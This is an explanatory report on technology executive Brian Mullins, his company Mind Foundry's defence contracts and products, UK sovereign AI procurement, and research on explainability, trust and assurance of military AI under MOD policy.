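# Brian Mullins on AI in UK defence and national security

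## Who Brian Mullins is and what he has said on the record

Brian Mullins is a technology executive from Southern California who ran Mind Foundry, a machine learning company in Oxford, from 2019 until the first half of 2025. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Mind Foundry sells it for uses where mistakes have serious consequences, chiefly in insurance, infrastructure and defence. Mullins was in charge when the company decided to enter the defence sector, a decision it dates to 2021 in its response to the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review.

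The main customer in that market is the Ministry of Defence (MOD), the UK government department that runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. Its research agency is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) funds early-stage ideas from companies and universities on the MOD's behalf.

Mullins has said little in public about military AI. Three podcast interviews are relevant, and only one of them had defence as a main subject.

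### Career and departure

Mullins gives the fullest account of his early career in Beauty at Work's *What's Beautiful About AI?*, an interview with the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan. He studied engineering at the US Merchant Marine Academy in New York, served as an engineering officer in the US Naval Reserve, and then worked at a naval warfare laboratory in San Diego as an employee of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. He remembers the laboratory as a place where people working on hardware, sensors, logistics and statistics could borrow from one another. He also first saw augmented reality there, which lays computer graphics over a live view of the world. He therefore has first-hand knowledge of American military research from around 2000, but nothing in his account of it involves the British armed forces.

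Mullins spent some years repairing factory robots and automation with a business he had started with friends. He then founded DAQRI, a Los Angeles company that built an augmented-reality display into a work helmet. He later stepped down as chief executive but kept a board seat, according to Business Insider's *The startup that built an augmented reality headset into a helmet*.

According to TechRound's *97. Mind Foundry*, the company appointed Mullins in Oxford in 2019. Its founders, two professors from the university's Machine Learning Research Group, wanted somebody to expand it. Mind Foundry was still small in 2024, when it had 85 employees and a turnover of £7.6 million, up 26% on the year before, according to Endole's *Mind Foundry Limited*, which republishes data from the UK company register. Its net assets fell by £7.7 million that year, to £1.9 million. These figures cover the whole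 business, of which defence was only one part.

Mullins stopped being chief executive at some point between late January and June 2025, but the exact date is uncertain. He still held the title in UKTN's *Should the UK import AI from abroad?* (2025), a podcast episode of 28 January. Endole records that he left the board on 28 February, but a director can resign and stay on as an executive. By June, Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* page listed Jiro Okochi, a financial software entrepreneur who had joined the board the previous October, as chairman and interim chief executive. No announcement of the change by Mullins or the company has come to light, nor has any statement by him on defence since.

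Okochi left the board in September 2025. Lindsay Chadwick, a commercial lawyer who had been chief operating officer under him, became a director that November, and by 2026 a newer version of Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* page listed her as chief executive. Al Bowman, who had run the defence business, was by then chief commercial officer. Under Mullins's successors, the company now introduces itself with the heading *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, a narrower pitch than the one he used to make.

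### The three interviews

The interview closest to the subject is "AI in High-Stakes Environments", an episode of *AI and Beyond*, a podcast series from the British defence technology company QinetiQ. QinetiQ's head of AI capability, Phininder Balaghan, spoke for about half an hour with Mullins and Bowman, a former member of the armed forces who led Mind Foundry's defence work. The episode almost certainly dates from December 2023. Wood (2023), a communications manager at Naimuri, where Balaghan also worked, announced the first episode of the series on 15 November, and the Mullins episode was the second. The hosting service's identifier for the episode also appears to contain a time stamp for 7 December.

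QinetiQ describes the conversation as covering the benefits and difficulties of bringing AI into settings such as defence and security, and ways to make AI more responsible and explainable (meaning that users and inspectors can more easily see why it gave a particular output). The description does not attribute a position to either guest, so it shows that Mullins discussed these questions but not what he said about them. QinetiQ was Mind Foundry's commercial partner at the time, so neither side had much reason to press the other.

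The most recent of the three episodes is from January 2025. UKTN, a news outlet for the British technology industry, reports that Mullins talked about using AI with precision in high-risk situations and about the economic effects of American dominance of the industry. He also suggested there were reasons to be positive about Donald Trump's election. The outlet's summary mentions defence only as one of the areas in which Mind Foundry works. The question in the title is UKTN's, and the summary does not include his answer.

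The conversation with Vaidyanathan is the longest in written form and the least concerned with military matters. It has no printed date, but Mullins gives his handle "on X", the name Twitter took in July 2023, so he recorded it after that and before he left the company. He says nothing about UK defence or weapons. He explains how he thinks about AI in general, and some of that is relevant to military use.

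His central claim to Beauty at Work is that AI which affects people's lives needs the same treatment as safety-critical systems in engineering. He argues that buyers are too easily seduced by speed and performance when they do not know how a product works. A developer should be able to explain what the data represent and how they were collected, which types of model suit the problem, what decisions people will make based on the system's recommendations, and how the whole system could fail. His example is insurance, where a false accusation of fraud could destroy a customer's life. He also expects people and machines together to do better than either alone, and cites chess tournaments in which mixed teams beat grandmasters. He concedes that programs playing alone now win most of the time, which weakens the example.

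Mullins says "we're nowhere near" superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He gives three reasons. Nothing in the systems he describes keeps running after a single request, so consciousness has nowhere to emerge. They are far less complex than a human brain and body. And all the text available for training a language model contains less information than an average child has taken in through their eyes by the age of four.

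These arguments are mostly about awareness and human-like experience. They do much less to show that a machine could not outperform people at planning or at breaking into computer networks, which is what a defence ministry would care about. Mullins's own comparison supports this, since he says a submarine does not swim but goes through the water very well. The first reason has also become weaker, because AI agents now store their earlier work and return to it during long tasks.

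Mullins worries more about people's choices. He told Beauty at Work that the most dangerous decision in AI is the one people make about what to do with it, and that talk of an alien intelligence makes them worse at deciding. His example is a therapy chatbot with a million customers. A single fault could harm all of them at once, and he doubts that anyone can yet prevent such a chatbot from encouraging bad behaviour. He compares the likely result to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

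Only Mullins's remarks on deepfakes, the realistic fake videos that AI can produce, bear directly on national security. He thinks fear of them is exaggerated. He says that states have been able to afford convincing special effects for decades, and that the public quickly learns to resist new tricks, as it did with clickbait headlines. But a few sentences later he praises the same technology because it could let an individual make a film with a studio's production values. If it does, almost anybody could also afford to make fakes that once required a state's budget, a point he does not address.

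### Colleagues' articles and company texts

Mind Foundry has published much more on defence than Mullins has said about it, and much of that material is signed by someone else or unsigned. The company's *Leadership Team* page from Okochi's time links to an article on detecting drones by sound, signed by Syreeta Cummings, and one on combining data from different sensors, signed by Nick Sherman, the chief growth officer. "AI in the Loop", which proposes inserting machines into human work instead of humans into automated work, appears in Mind Foundry's list of articles under the company's name. The reply to the Strategic Defence Review is also unsigned, and the executive it quotes is Chadwick.

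A view counts as Mullins's own only if he spoke or signed it. Articles by Cummings and Sherman are evidence only of their own views, and the same goes for Bowman's motto on the leadership page, that technology should enhance human expertise rather than replace it. An unsigned text gives the company's position on the day it appeared. Mullins was presumably content with the company's general line while he was chief executive, but that does not make him the author of its unsigned texts, and the presumption does not cover anything the company issued after he left.

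### The 2022 Defence AI Strategy

The policy that framed this market came out on 15 June 2022, about a year after Mind Foundry had entered it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) starts from the expectation that new weapons and floods of data will compress the time available for decisions, often beyond what people can manage unaided. It has four objectives:

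- Make defence "AI ready", by training leaders and staff, recruiting specialists, treating data as a strategic asset and setting up a Defence AI Centre.
- Adopt AI quickly and widely, rolling out mature techniques at once while paying for research into newer ones.
- Strengthen the British companies and universities that work on AI for defence and security, with clearer signals of demand, simpler access to defence data and more openings for small and medium-sized firms.
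- Shape the development of AI abroad in favour of security, stability and democratic values, which includes keeping nuclear weapons under human political control whatever use the UK makes of AI.

The third objective mattered most to a company of 85 people. The strategy also gives an example of the kind of product such a company might sell. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade on exercise in Estonia tried a machine learning system that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this the first use of AI on a British Army operation. It reports that planning took much less time than it took the human team, with results as good or better, but gives no figures. Software that sorts or interprets information for a person who then decides is called decision support.

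A companion policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), deals with safety, law and ethics. The MOD wrote its ethical principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. There are five:

- Human-centricity: those who develop and use a system must consider its effects on people, good and bad, throughout its life.
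- Responsibility: identifiable humans must answer for what a system does and have clearly defined means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and its designers must build in the means for them to do so.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unintended biases and harms and reduce them, including any that emerge as a system learns or moves to a new use.
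- Reliability: a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The principles cover everything from back-office software to the battlefield, so they cannot contain thresholds. They require users to understand a supplier's product but do not specify how much understanding is enough for a given task. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) leaves such judgements to be made case by case, including those about autonomy. It does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Dstl has an advisory role, supporting the MOD's chief scientific adviser on technical questions.

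Faculty, a rival British AI company, responded on the day the strategy was published. In a short piece titled *Our response to the UK's Defence AI strategy*, Faculty's head of defence, van der Lem (2022), welcomed the emphasis on teams of humans and machines, promised AI that would be safe, ethical and explainable, and mentioned the company's existing work in the sector.

No response by Mullins or Mind Foundry is known, from that day or later. Perhaps the most likely reason is that the company was new to defence and had little work there to advertise. The silence is not evidence that he agreed or disagreed with the strategy. His comments to Beauty at Work about knowing how a system can fail resemble the MOD's principle of understanding, but he made them at least a year later, used insurance and therapy as his examples, and did not mention the MOD.

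## Mind Foundry's defence contracts and the case for British-made AI

Public records show two defence contracts from Mullins's years in charge, both for research with Dstl. Together they come to £508,680 over twenty months, equal to about 7% of the company's turnover in 2024. Mind Foundry's work as a subcontractor to larger firms might not appear in these records, so the total may understate its defence income.

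### Research for Dstl, 2021 to 2023

The first contract came through a DASA open call, in which companies propose their own ideas instead of answering a detailed specification. Contracts Finder (2022), the government's online register, lists the contract at £348,280, running from 1 December 2021 to 30 November 2022. The project's title, given in *Schedule 1*, was "Rapid Situational Awareness through AI and Real Time Social Media". Situational awareness is the military term for knowing what is happening around you, and social media can help because people often post pictures of events before any official report arrives. In the Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), MPs noted that Ukraine now uses AI on social media posts to locate Russian forces.

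Mind Foundry had to deliver a scope document, a prototype demonstration, and a final report with another demonstration. It also had to report progress every month. Dstl had the option to order testing and trials later.

The second contract, Project Gemini, used machine learning to identify radio signals and locate their sources. A notice on Contracts Finder (2022) gives its value as £160,400 and its dates as July 2022 to 31 July 2023. The purchase order from Dstl (2022) lists a design phase, a demonstration of algorithms and a final report. Neither contract required a finished product, and the published papers do not show whether the armed forces used the results.

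### The £19.9 million limit and the Ukraine pilot

A much larger figure, £19.9 million, appears in Stotles' *Mind Foundry Enterprise Agreement (UK5) Transparency Notice*, a copy of a government notice on a commercial site that tracks tenders. This is the upper limit on purchases of AI, software, data products and technical services from Mind Foundry under the agreement, which covers the whole MOD.

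The copy is undated, and the official original has not been found. However, the notice is a "UK5", a type that exists only under the Procurement Act 2023. The Act's rules took effect on 24 February 2025, four days before Mullins left the board, so the MOD almost certainly published the notice after he had stopped being a director, though he may still have been chief executive.

The limit is the most the MOD can spend under the agreement, and the MOD could spend far less. Similar agreements with other companies show how this works. The Ministry of Defence's *Janes Enterprise Agreement Lite* (2026) describes a "contracting mechanism" for buying software licences from Janes, a defence intelligence publisher. According to Defence Digital's *Hadean EA Lite*, the MOD's technology arm wanted an agreement with the simulation company Hadean partly to test whether there was demand for its products.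 ADS's *Adarga awarded expanded Defence Support AI contract* reports that Adarga, another small British AI firm, has an agreement worth "up to £12 million" and announced a separate contract under it as new business. These are all "Lite" agreements, so they are not exact comparisons, but the MOD also calls Mind Foundry's a "headroom agreement". How much the MOD has ordered from Mind Foundry so far is not known.

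Mind Foundry's most recent defence project is a pilot under the AI partnership that Britain and Ukraine signed on 24 August 2026. The government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), names Sintela, Skyral and Mind Foundry as the three British companies running pilots. The partnership gives Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian store of battlefield images for training AI models. One pilot turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding military bases, and another explores low-power chips for drones and robots. The government has not said which company is doing which work or how much it is paying them.

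### Products and partners

Mind Foundry's two named defence products both deal largely with sound. NIGHTINGALE is for sonar operators, who have to pick out the steady tones of engines and propellers from a noisy sea. The software speeds up this analysis and puts the most likely threats first, according to Mind Foundry's entry in the directory of ADS, the defence industry's trade body. The company has tried it with the MOD and the French defence company Thales on Sonar 2087, which Royal Navy frigates tow, according to a Mind Foundry case study. It has also paired NIGHTINGALE with a smaller towed sonar from the British company SEA. Mind Foundry says that in this pairing, the software sorts the sound on vessels with few or no crew and passes contacts of interest to operators elsewhere.

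SENTRY combines data from several sensors into one picture of what is moving nearby. It can use sensors already in place or devices soldiers already carry. Mind Foundry markets it for detecting drones and quotes an unnamed "Senior MOD Intelligence Lead" who calls it "game-changing". The quotation suggests that somebody in the MOD has seen the product and liked it, but neither the quotation nor the Sonar 2087 trial is evidence of a purchase.

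All of this relies on other companies' hardware, which Mind Foundry presents as a deliberate choice. Its paper *The Business of AI in UK Defence and National Security* dates from early 2025, probably while Mullins was still chief executive, but attributes nothing to him. The company writes that it is not an expert in hardware or in fitting large systems together, so it looks for partners who are. It claims it can build a prototype in weeks once users, officials and manufacturers are all involved and have a reason to cooperate, though getting them to that point is the slow part.

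The article also argues that small firms win work by writing the best bid instead of building the best system, and that the MOD's requirement documents are rigid and remote from the people who will use the product. Its example is a requirement to classify every signal in an area, when the operator may only need to know which signals are unusual. A supplier that followed the document would then build the wrong thing. The criticism is plausible, but a company that prefers demonstrations to paperwork has an obvious interest in making it.

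QinetiQ, which interviewed Mullins and Bowman for its podcast in 2023, was one such partner. BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence manufacturer, is another. In autumn 2025 it was working with Mind Foundry on AI to process sensor signals, according to GovConExec's *BAE Systems Invests in AI Partnership With Oxford Dynamics for Battlespace Tech*. BAE bought a stake in Oxford Dynamics, a different Oxford company, but the article mentions no investment in Mind Foundry.

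### The economic case against imports

In January 2025, Mullins was interviewed on UKTN's *The Podcast*, hosted by Jane Wakefield, in an episode whose title was the question of whether Britain should import AI. UKTN's written summaries leave out his answer. The simplest economic argument against importing, which may or may not be his, is that automation saves a government money, but paying for foreign software sends money out of the country, so a government gains nothing by automating with imported software.

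Both premises are broadly true, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a department spends £10 million a year on staff who check forms, and then buys foreign software that does the same job for £4 million. The department saves £6 million. For the country as a whole, the result depends on what the staff do next:

- If they move to other work worth £10 million, Britain is £6 million better off, even though the whole licence fee has gone abroad.
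- If their new work is worth only £4 million, the gain and the fee cancel out, and the conclusion holds.
- If they find no work at all, Britain is £4 million worse off.

The argument works in one special case, and it fits defence particularly badly because the armed forces often want AI to improve speed or accuracy rather than to cut the wage bill. For example, software that helps a sonar operator find a submarine sooner is useful wherever it was made.

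Buying from a British company would keep the £4 million in Britain, but the country would gain less than £4 million. The engineers who wrote the software could have done other useful work, and a British product that cost more or performed worse would reduce the benefit. Some of the money paid to a foreign company also stays in Britain. Palantir, the American data analytics company, for example, had about 1,000 employees there in 2025.

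A better economic argument is that an import can save money today but leave the country with fewer British suppliers in ten years. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at the University of Cambridge, argues that public services adopting AI tend to choose established technology companies. British AI firms then lack "anchor customers", large, dependable buyers who provide revenue and proof that a product works. Without them the firms struggle to grow, and the next public buyer has even less reason to choose one. The argument depends on the British firms being good enough to succeed once they have a customer, which a government cannot easily know in advance.

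Mullins was running Mind Foundry, a British company that sold software to the British government, so he and the company stood to gain from any argument for buying British. Such arguments may still be right, but this financial interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't share it.

### What the Defence Committee found

The Defence Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the MOD, published its report 18 days before the podcast. The report lists Mind Foundry among the small companies in the sector. Simona Soare of Lancaster University, a witness to the committee, estimated that 75–80% of the companies in the sector were small enterprises or start-ups, and that fewer than one start-up in five lasts four years. She said that start-ups need regular work or cash to survive, and that the MOD often moves too slowly to provide either.

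The committee concluded that complex procurement and the difficulty of getting security clearance for staff were keeping smaller suppliers out. It also found that the MOD tends to fix technical requirements too early, which discourages companies from suggesting AI. The committee considered the MOD's official guide to possible uses of AI too vague to give investors confidence.

These findings support the Bennett School's account more than the argument about licence fees. The barriers are mostly slow processes, paperwork and unclear demand, which would also hold back a small foreign company. Removing them would help Mind Foundry without giving preference to British products. Some who gave evidence to the committee were also pessimistic about competing directly with the American industry, saying Britain could not match its scale and investment.

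### Dependence on a supplier

A country that relies on a foreign supplier for AI may find in a crisis that the supplier, or the supplier's government, can restrict what the country does. This argument for British-made AI is separate from the question of where the money goes. It is the main case for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, run and change without depending on foreign suppliers.

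There is no evidence that Mullins makes this argument. UKTN's summary of the episode mentions the "economic implications" of American dominance but not a security risk. His positive remarks about Donald Trump's election would also be odd if he worried that Washington might cut Britain off. He may have made the security case elsewhere.

The MOD's dealings with Palantir show why the case for British-made AI matters. On 18 September 2025 the defence secretary, John Healey, signed a partnership under which Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. The government's announcement, *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* (2025), put the possible defence work at up to £750 million over five years, including tools for planning and targeting. Palantir also promised to mentor small British companies and help them sell in the United States. The announcement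 names none of these companies, so it is not evidence of a link with Mind Foundry.

A contract with Palantir followed on 30 December, without competition. It is worth £240.6 million over three years from April 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), or about twelve times the limit on Mind Foundry's agreement. The MOD had given its reasons for not holding a competition two weeks earlier, in a notice titled *UK5* (2025). It said that its data analysis runs on an architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support. Changing supplier would mean rebuilding that architecture, getting it through security accreditation again and retraining staff, which would disrupt military operations already under way.

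This is an official admission that the MOD cannot easily leave one of its main software suppliers. The government had promised in September that the data would remain "sovereign", but control of the data does not remove the dependence on the software. A British company that sold an equally closed product could create the same dependence. A foreign supplier adds the risk that another government will intervene, for example through export controls. The Defence Committee heard a proposal for systems with open designs, which would address the dependence on any supplier, British or foreign, by letting the MOD replace one company's component with another's.

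The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for more British suppliers of advanced technology. Mind Foundry replied that it had been building "UK Sovereign AI" since 2021, but its reply does little to show how its products would help. Chadwick, not Mullins, speaks for the company in the reply, calling the review's ambitions "urgent and necessary" and looking forward to working with the MOD and larger contractors. The company explains the "sovereign" label by its Oxford origins and by products that users can understand. Neither shows that the MOD could keep the software running if a foreign supplier of chips or cloud computing withdrew.

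Complete independence is probably not a sensible test. James Wise, who chairs the government's Sovereign AI unit, told Anglofuturism that making every layer of the technology at home would be "beyond a Manhattan project". He wants Britain to have enough power that "no one can turn you off".

The government has begun to buy on that basis. On 2 December 2026, it announced the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Mind Foundry was not one of them. The scheme has £180 million and makes the government an early customer, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026). This is close to what the Bennett School thought was missing. Arondite, a British defence firm, will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed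 forces swap AI models from different suppliers without changing the underlying systems. If it works, a supplier's nationality will matter less, because the MOD could replace a model that another country withdrew. Small British companies might also get trials more easily, although the MOD would be able to drop them just as easily.

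## Trust, explainability and assurance in military decisions

Being able to swap one supplier's AI model for another is only useful if the MOD can tell which model works. Mullins and Mind Foundry have mostly approached that problem through explainability, the idea that people should be able to see how a system reaches its answers. The MOD puts more weight on testing. Experiments suggest that explanations help users less than Mind Foundry assumes.

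### What the terms mean

Four terms need separate definitions:

- Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could hurt them.
- Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely whether it deserves that trust.
- Explainability is how far users and inspectors can see why a system gave a particular output.
- Assurance is evidence, organised into an argument, about how much confidence a system deserves.

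The distinction between trust and trustworthiness follows *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026). The definition of assurance comes from *Laying the Groundwork*, a progress report on responsible AI by the UK Ministry of Defence (2025).

Trust, explainability and assurance can each exist without the others. A rule that flags every sound above a certain volume is easy to explain but useless for finding submarines. A neural network, which passes data through many layers of simple calculations, may find them reliably even though nobody can explain why it flagged a particular sound. If the network is reliable but untested, it is trustworthy without assurance. Good assurance can also show that a system is bad. A crew may trust a poor detector because its first few alerts were right, or switch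 off a good one after a single embarrassing mistake. According to Everett and colleagues, trust falls quickly when people see an algorithm fail, especially at a task they consider easy.

Trust is also different from use. Some people say they trust a system but never use it, and others follow AI advice they say they distrust. Their behaviour matters more to a commander than their stated trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To avoid both, users have to be able to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

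### Mullins on generative AI

Mullins made his clearest statement on the subject nearly four years ago, when he spoke to Fortune in February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. Kahn (2023), in *Why generative A.I. isn’t ready for ‘high stakes’*, explains that generative systems, which produce text or images, sometimes invent facts and present them confidently. Mullins told him that this made them "absolutely not appropriate in high stakes", because they could fail in too many unforeseen ways. The article was mainly about a new insurance laboratory in Oxford, and Kahn quotes nothing from Mullins about military use.

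Mind Foundry was selling an alternative, and Kahn describes many of its methods as older statistical models that are much more transparent. Stephen Roberts, one of the company's founders, called them "humble and honest", meaning that they can warn a user when a prediction is uncertain or when new data look unfamiliar. Such warnings are useful, but they need testing like any other output. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 700 should be right, and the only way to check is to count the correct ones.

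Mullins's remarks on the subject in the QinetiQ podcast are not known. He was less absolute in his interview with Beauty at Work, where he accepted that people might learn to measure the risk in systems such as therapy chatbots. He also said developers need to work out how much understanding a given use requires.

The MOD has since moved towards the technology he ruled out. In its letter to staff of 10 June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), John Healey and four other defence leaders said they aimed to make "frontier" models available as soon as possible at every security classification. These are the most capable general-purpose generative models. The leaders also plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to evaluate any model from any supplier for any task.

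Mullins's reason has held up better than his conclusion. The MOD's main directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), warns that believable but incorrect output from language models may mislead operators into poor decisions. However, models have become far more capable since early 2023, so excluding all of them would now deprive the armed forces of much more. Testing individual models for specific tasks is a better response to the risk. No later statement by Mullins on the point is known.

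### Mind Foundry's case for explanation

A TechRound interview with Mind Foundry names no speaker, so the views in it are the company's. Mind Foundry says people cannot trust a system, or rely on it to make the right decision, unless they understand how and why it decides. It criticises developers who add explanations as "an afterthought", and says it treats explainability as part of a model's performance and avoids designs that are hard to examine.

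There is a good technical reason to build explanation into an AI system. A tool added later often estimates which inputs affected the output, and its account may not match what the model did. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) say that most methods of explaining AI are of this "post-hoc" kind and generally do not describe cause and effect. They also cite research showing that the reasoning a language model writes before its answer may not be the real basis for the answer.

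A company that avoids hard-to-explain designs may also avoid the one that detects best. Mullins told Beauty at Work that some methods work faster but sacrifice understanding. He saw a tension between innovation and robustness but no conflict. He is probably right for some tasks and wrong for others, and only a comparison of rival models could show which.

Mind Foundry's *Humans vs AI*, an unsigned article about what the company calls "the trust paradox", also argues that people forgive a human who fails repeatedly but expect a machine to be almost flawless. If a model is right 84% of the time, they discuss how to bring it closer to 100% and seldom ask how well a person would do in the same conditions. In one of the article's examples, a radar operator picks out the weak signal of a low, slow drone. The operator may be very good, or may be lucky, near the start of a shift, or familiar with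 that type of signal.

The comparison with people is fair, but part of the double standard is reasonable. Mind Foundry acknowledges that a flaw in one copy of a system could be present in every copy. Human operators tend to make different mistakes at different times. A hundred copies of one detector could all miss the same submarine, and an enemy who discovered the gap could exploit it against a whole fleet. Mind Foundry answers, correctly, that a single fix also repairs every copy, but somebody has to find the fault first.

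### Whether explanations help

The claim that people cannot trust what they do not understand is not literally true, since most airline passengers could not explain how a wing produces lift. Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between the explainability of an AI system and users' trust in it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped to create a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculation made little difference to these residents, who trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had built it.

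A more charitable reading of Mind Foundry's claim is that people should not rely on what they do not understand. If so, explanations should help users accept good advice and reject bad advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 adverts were reasonable or too high. All received advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time, and half also saw written explanations of the advice.

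With explanations, participants accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9% without them. But they got no better at catching mistakes. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points because they agreed more often with advice that was usually right. Even the best of the four groups judged only 66.9% of the prices correctly, so its members would have done better on average by accepting the advice every time.

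The experiment is also relevant to products that combine sensors, such as SENTRY. Some participants saw the AI's combined verdict alongside separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They accepted more of the correct advice than people who saw only the combined verdict, but they rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). The extra detail changed behaviour only when the two separate verdicts agreed. Participants treated agreement as proof that the AI was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the adverts so that it was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. Agreement between a camera and a microphone is usually better evidence, but operators could make the same error if both sensors shared a weakness.

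The participants were members of the public paid £2.50 for about 17 minutes of work, and trained sonar operators might get more out of an explanation. But the wider research is not much more encouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added nothing further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This goes against Mullins's expectation that the combination will outperform both.

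### An invented sonar example

The numbers in this example are made up and do not describe NIGHTINGALE, Mind Foundry's sonar software, or any other real product. Suppose a detector analyses 10,000 sounds, 10 of them from submarines. It catches 90% of the submarines and wrongly flags 1% of the other sounds.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other sounds | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
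| All sounds | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies about 99% of the sounds correctly, but only about 8% of its alerts are real. A detector that never raised an alert would classify about 99.9% of them correctly and find no submarines. A single accuracy figure, like the 84% in Mind Foundry's article, is therefore a poor guide when the target is rare.

An explanation can help the operator judge the 109 alerts. The software might show that it flagged a sound because of a steady tone typical of a propeller, and the operator might recognise a fishing boat known to be nearby. If operators could dismiss 90 of the false alerts in this way and keep all nine real ones, nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real. But if explanations only made operators more willing to accept alerts, as happened with the car buyers, most of the extra alerts they accepted would be false.

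Explaining alerts cannot help with the tenth submarine, because the detector raised no alert for it. Testers need to play the detector recordings whose source is already known to measure both how many submarines it misses and how often it raises false alarms. The false alarm rate may change from place to place. If it rose to 3% in a busy shipping lane, there would be about 300 false alerts, and fewer than 3% of all alerts would be real.

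Testing has limits too. If the detector caught 9 submarines out of 10 in a trial, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. A good trial would need many more recordings. It would also need operators, because the only way to learn whether they use the explanations well is to measure it.

### What the MOD requires

In JSP 936, the MOD accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain a machine learning system's individual decisions in terms people understand. It says what matters is how well the system performs, which makes testing "critically important".

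The directive's wording reflects this priority. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. MOD teams must demonstrate that a system works across the full range of conditions it is designed for, including realistic extremes, and that it behaves safely outside them. By contrast, models *should* offer explanations and measures of uncertainty that the people concerned can understand. Teams must still identify everyone who deals with a system and work out how much each group needs to understand about it. The MOD also considers it critical that training teaches users a system's limits and how to adjust their trust to suit the conditions.

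Mind Foundry's built-in explanations and the uncertainty warnings Roberts described fit these recommendations, but the company's claim that trust is impossible without understanding does not. A supplier could in principle satisfy JSP 936 with an opaque model and excellent test results, but not with a transparent model and no test results. Mullins's question about how much understanding a given use requires is closer to the MOD's position than the company's statement to TechRound.

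The MOD agrees with Mind Foundry that machines should be compared with people. Where AI replaces a human decision, a team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. For example, if software takes over route planning, the risk of failure should be no higher than when people planned the routes. To make that argument, the team needs to know how well people did the job, and Mind Foundry is right that organisations often have not measured this.

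MOD teams must also require suppliers to provide evidence that they can deliver a product to a level of confidence that suits its use. The MOD must not adopt a system if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

It is less clear how far the MOD follows these rules in practice. It introduced JSP 936 as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Eleven months later, in *Laying the Groundwork*, it described its progress as "at a formative stage". That report summarises statements from 17 defence organisations, each of which has a senior officer responsible for AI. The biggest problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. The organisations also reported a growing need for suppliers to show that they comply with legal and ethical frameworks. The MOD was reporting on itself, so its favourable claims are probably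 less informative than the problems it admitted.

The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards created with Dstl.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, also treats expertise as a central problem. Specialist judgement is needed to tell whether an AI system works as intended, and CSIS wants the MOD to become a more "intelligent customer" and develop a market in assurance. Without enough specialists, the MOD could easily give explanations too much weight, because a supplier can present a clear explanation in a short demonstration, but judging whether test results are good enough takes skills the MOD is short of.

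## Human control and the ethics of military AI

Testing can show how often a system is right, but somebody still has to decide whether to act on its output. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without that approval, are the hardest case. Mullins has no known position on them. His company has argued that the human in the loop is often an illusion and has proposed "AI in the loop" instead.

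### What Mullins has said

The written records of Mullins's three interviews contain nothing from him about weapons or how much control soldiers should keep over AI. UKTN reports only that he discussed the ethics of using AI. He may have said more in the recordings.

Mullins told Beauty at Work that society should think about which jobs AI takes over, and that he would prefer it to help with dangerous or repetitive work. His examples are civilian jobs involving plumbing, concrete and brick walls, though someone could use the same argument to defend robots that clear mines or even fight.

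Mullins could have made more use of one of his stories here. Mind Foundry's founders worked with a larger group on software that used the sound of mosquitoes, picked up by a mobile phone, to detect which ones carried malaria. Some of the volunteers could hear the difference too, and the models' predictions helped to show which of them were reliable. A navy could use the same method to learn which sonar operators catch a detector's mistakes.

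### The "AI in the loop" argument

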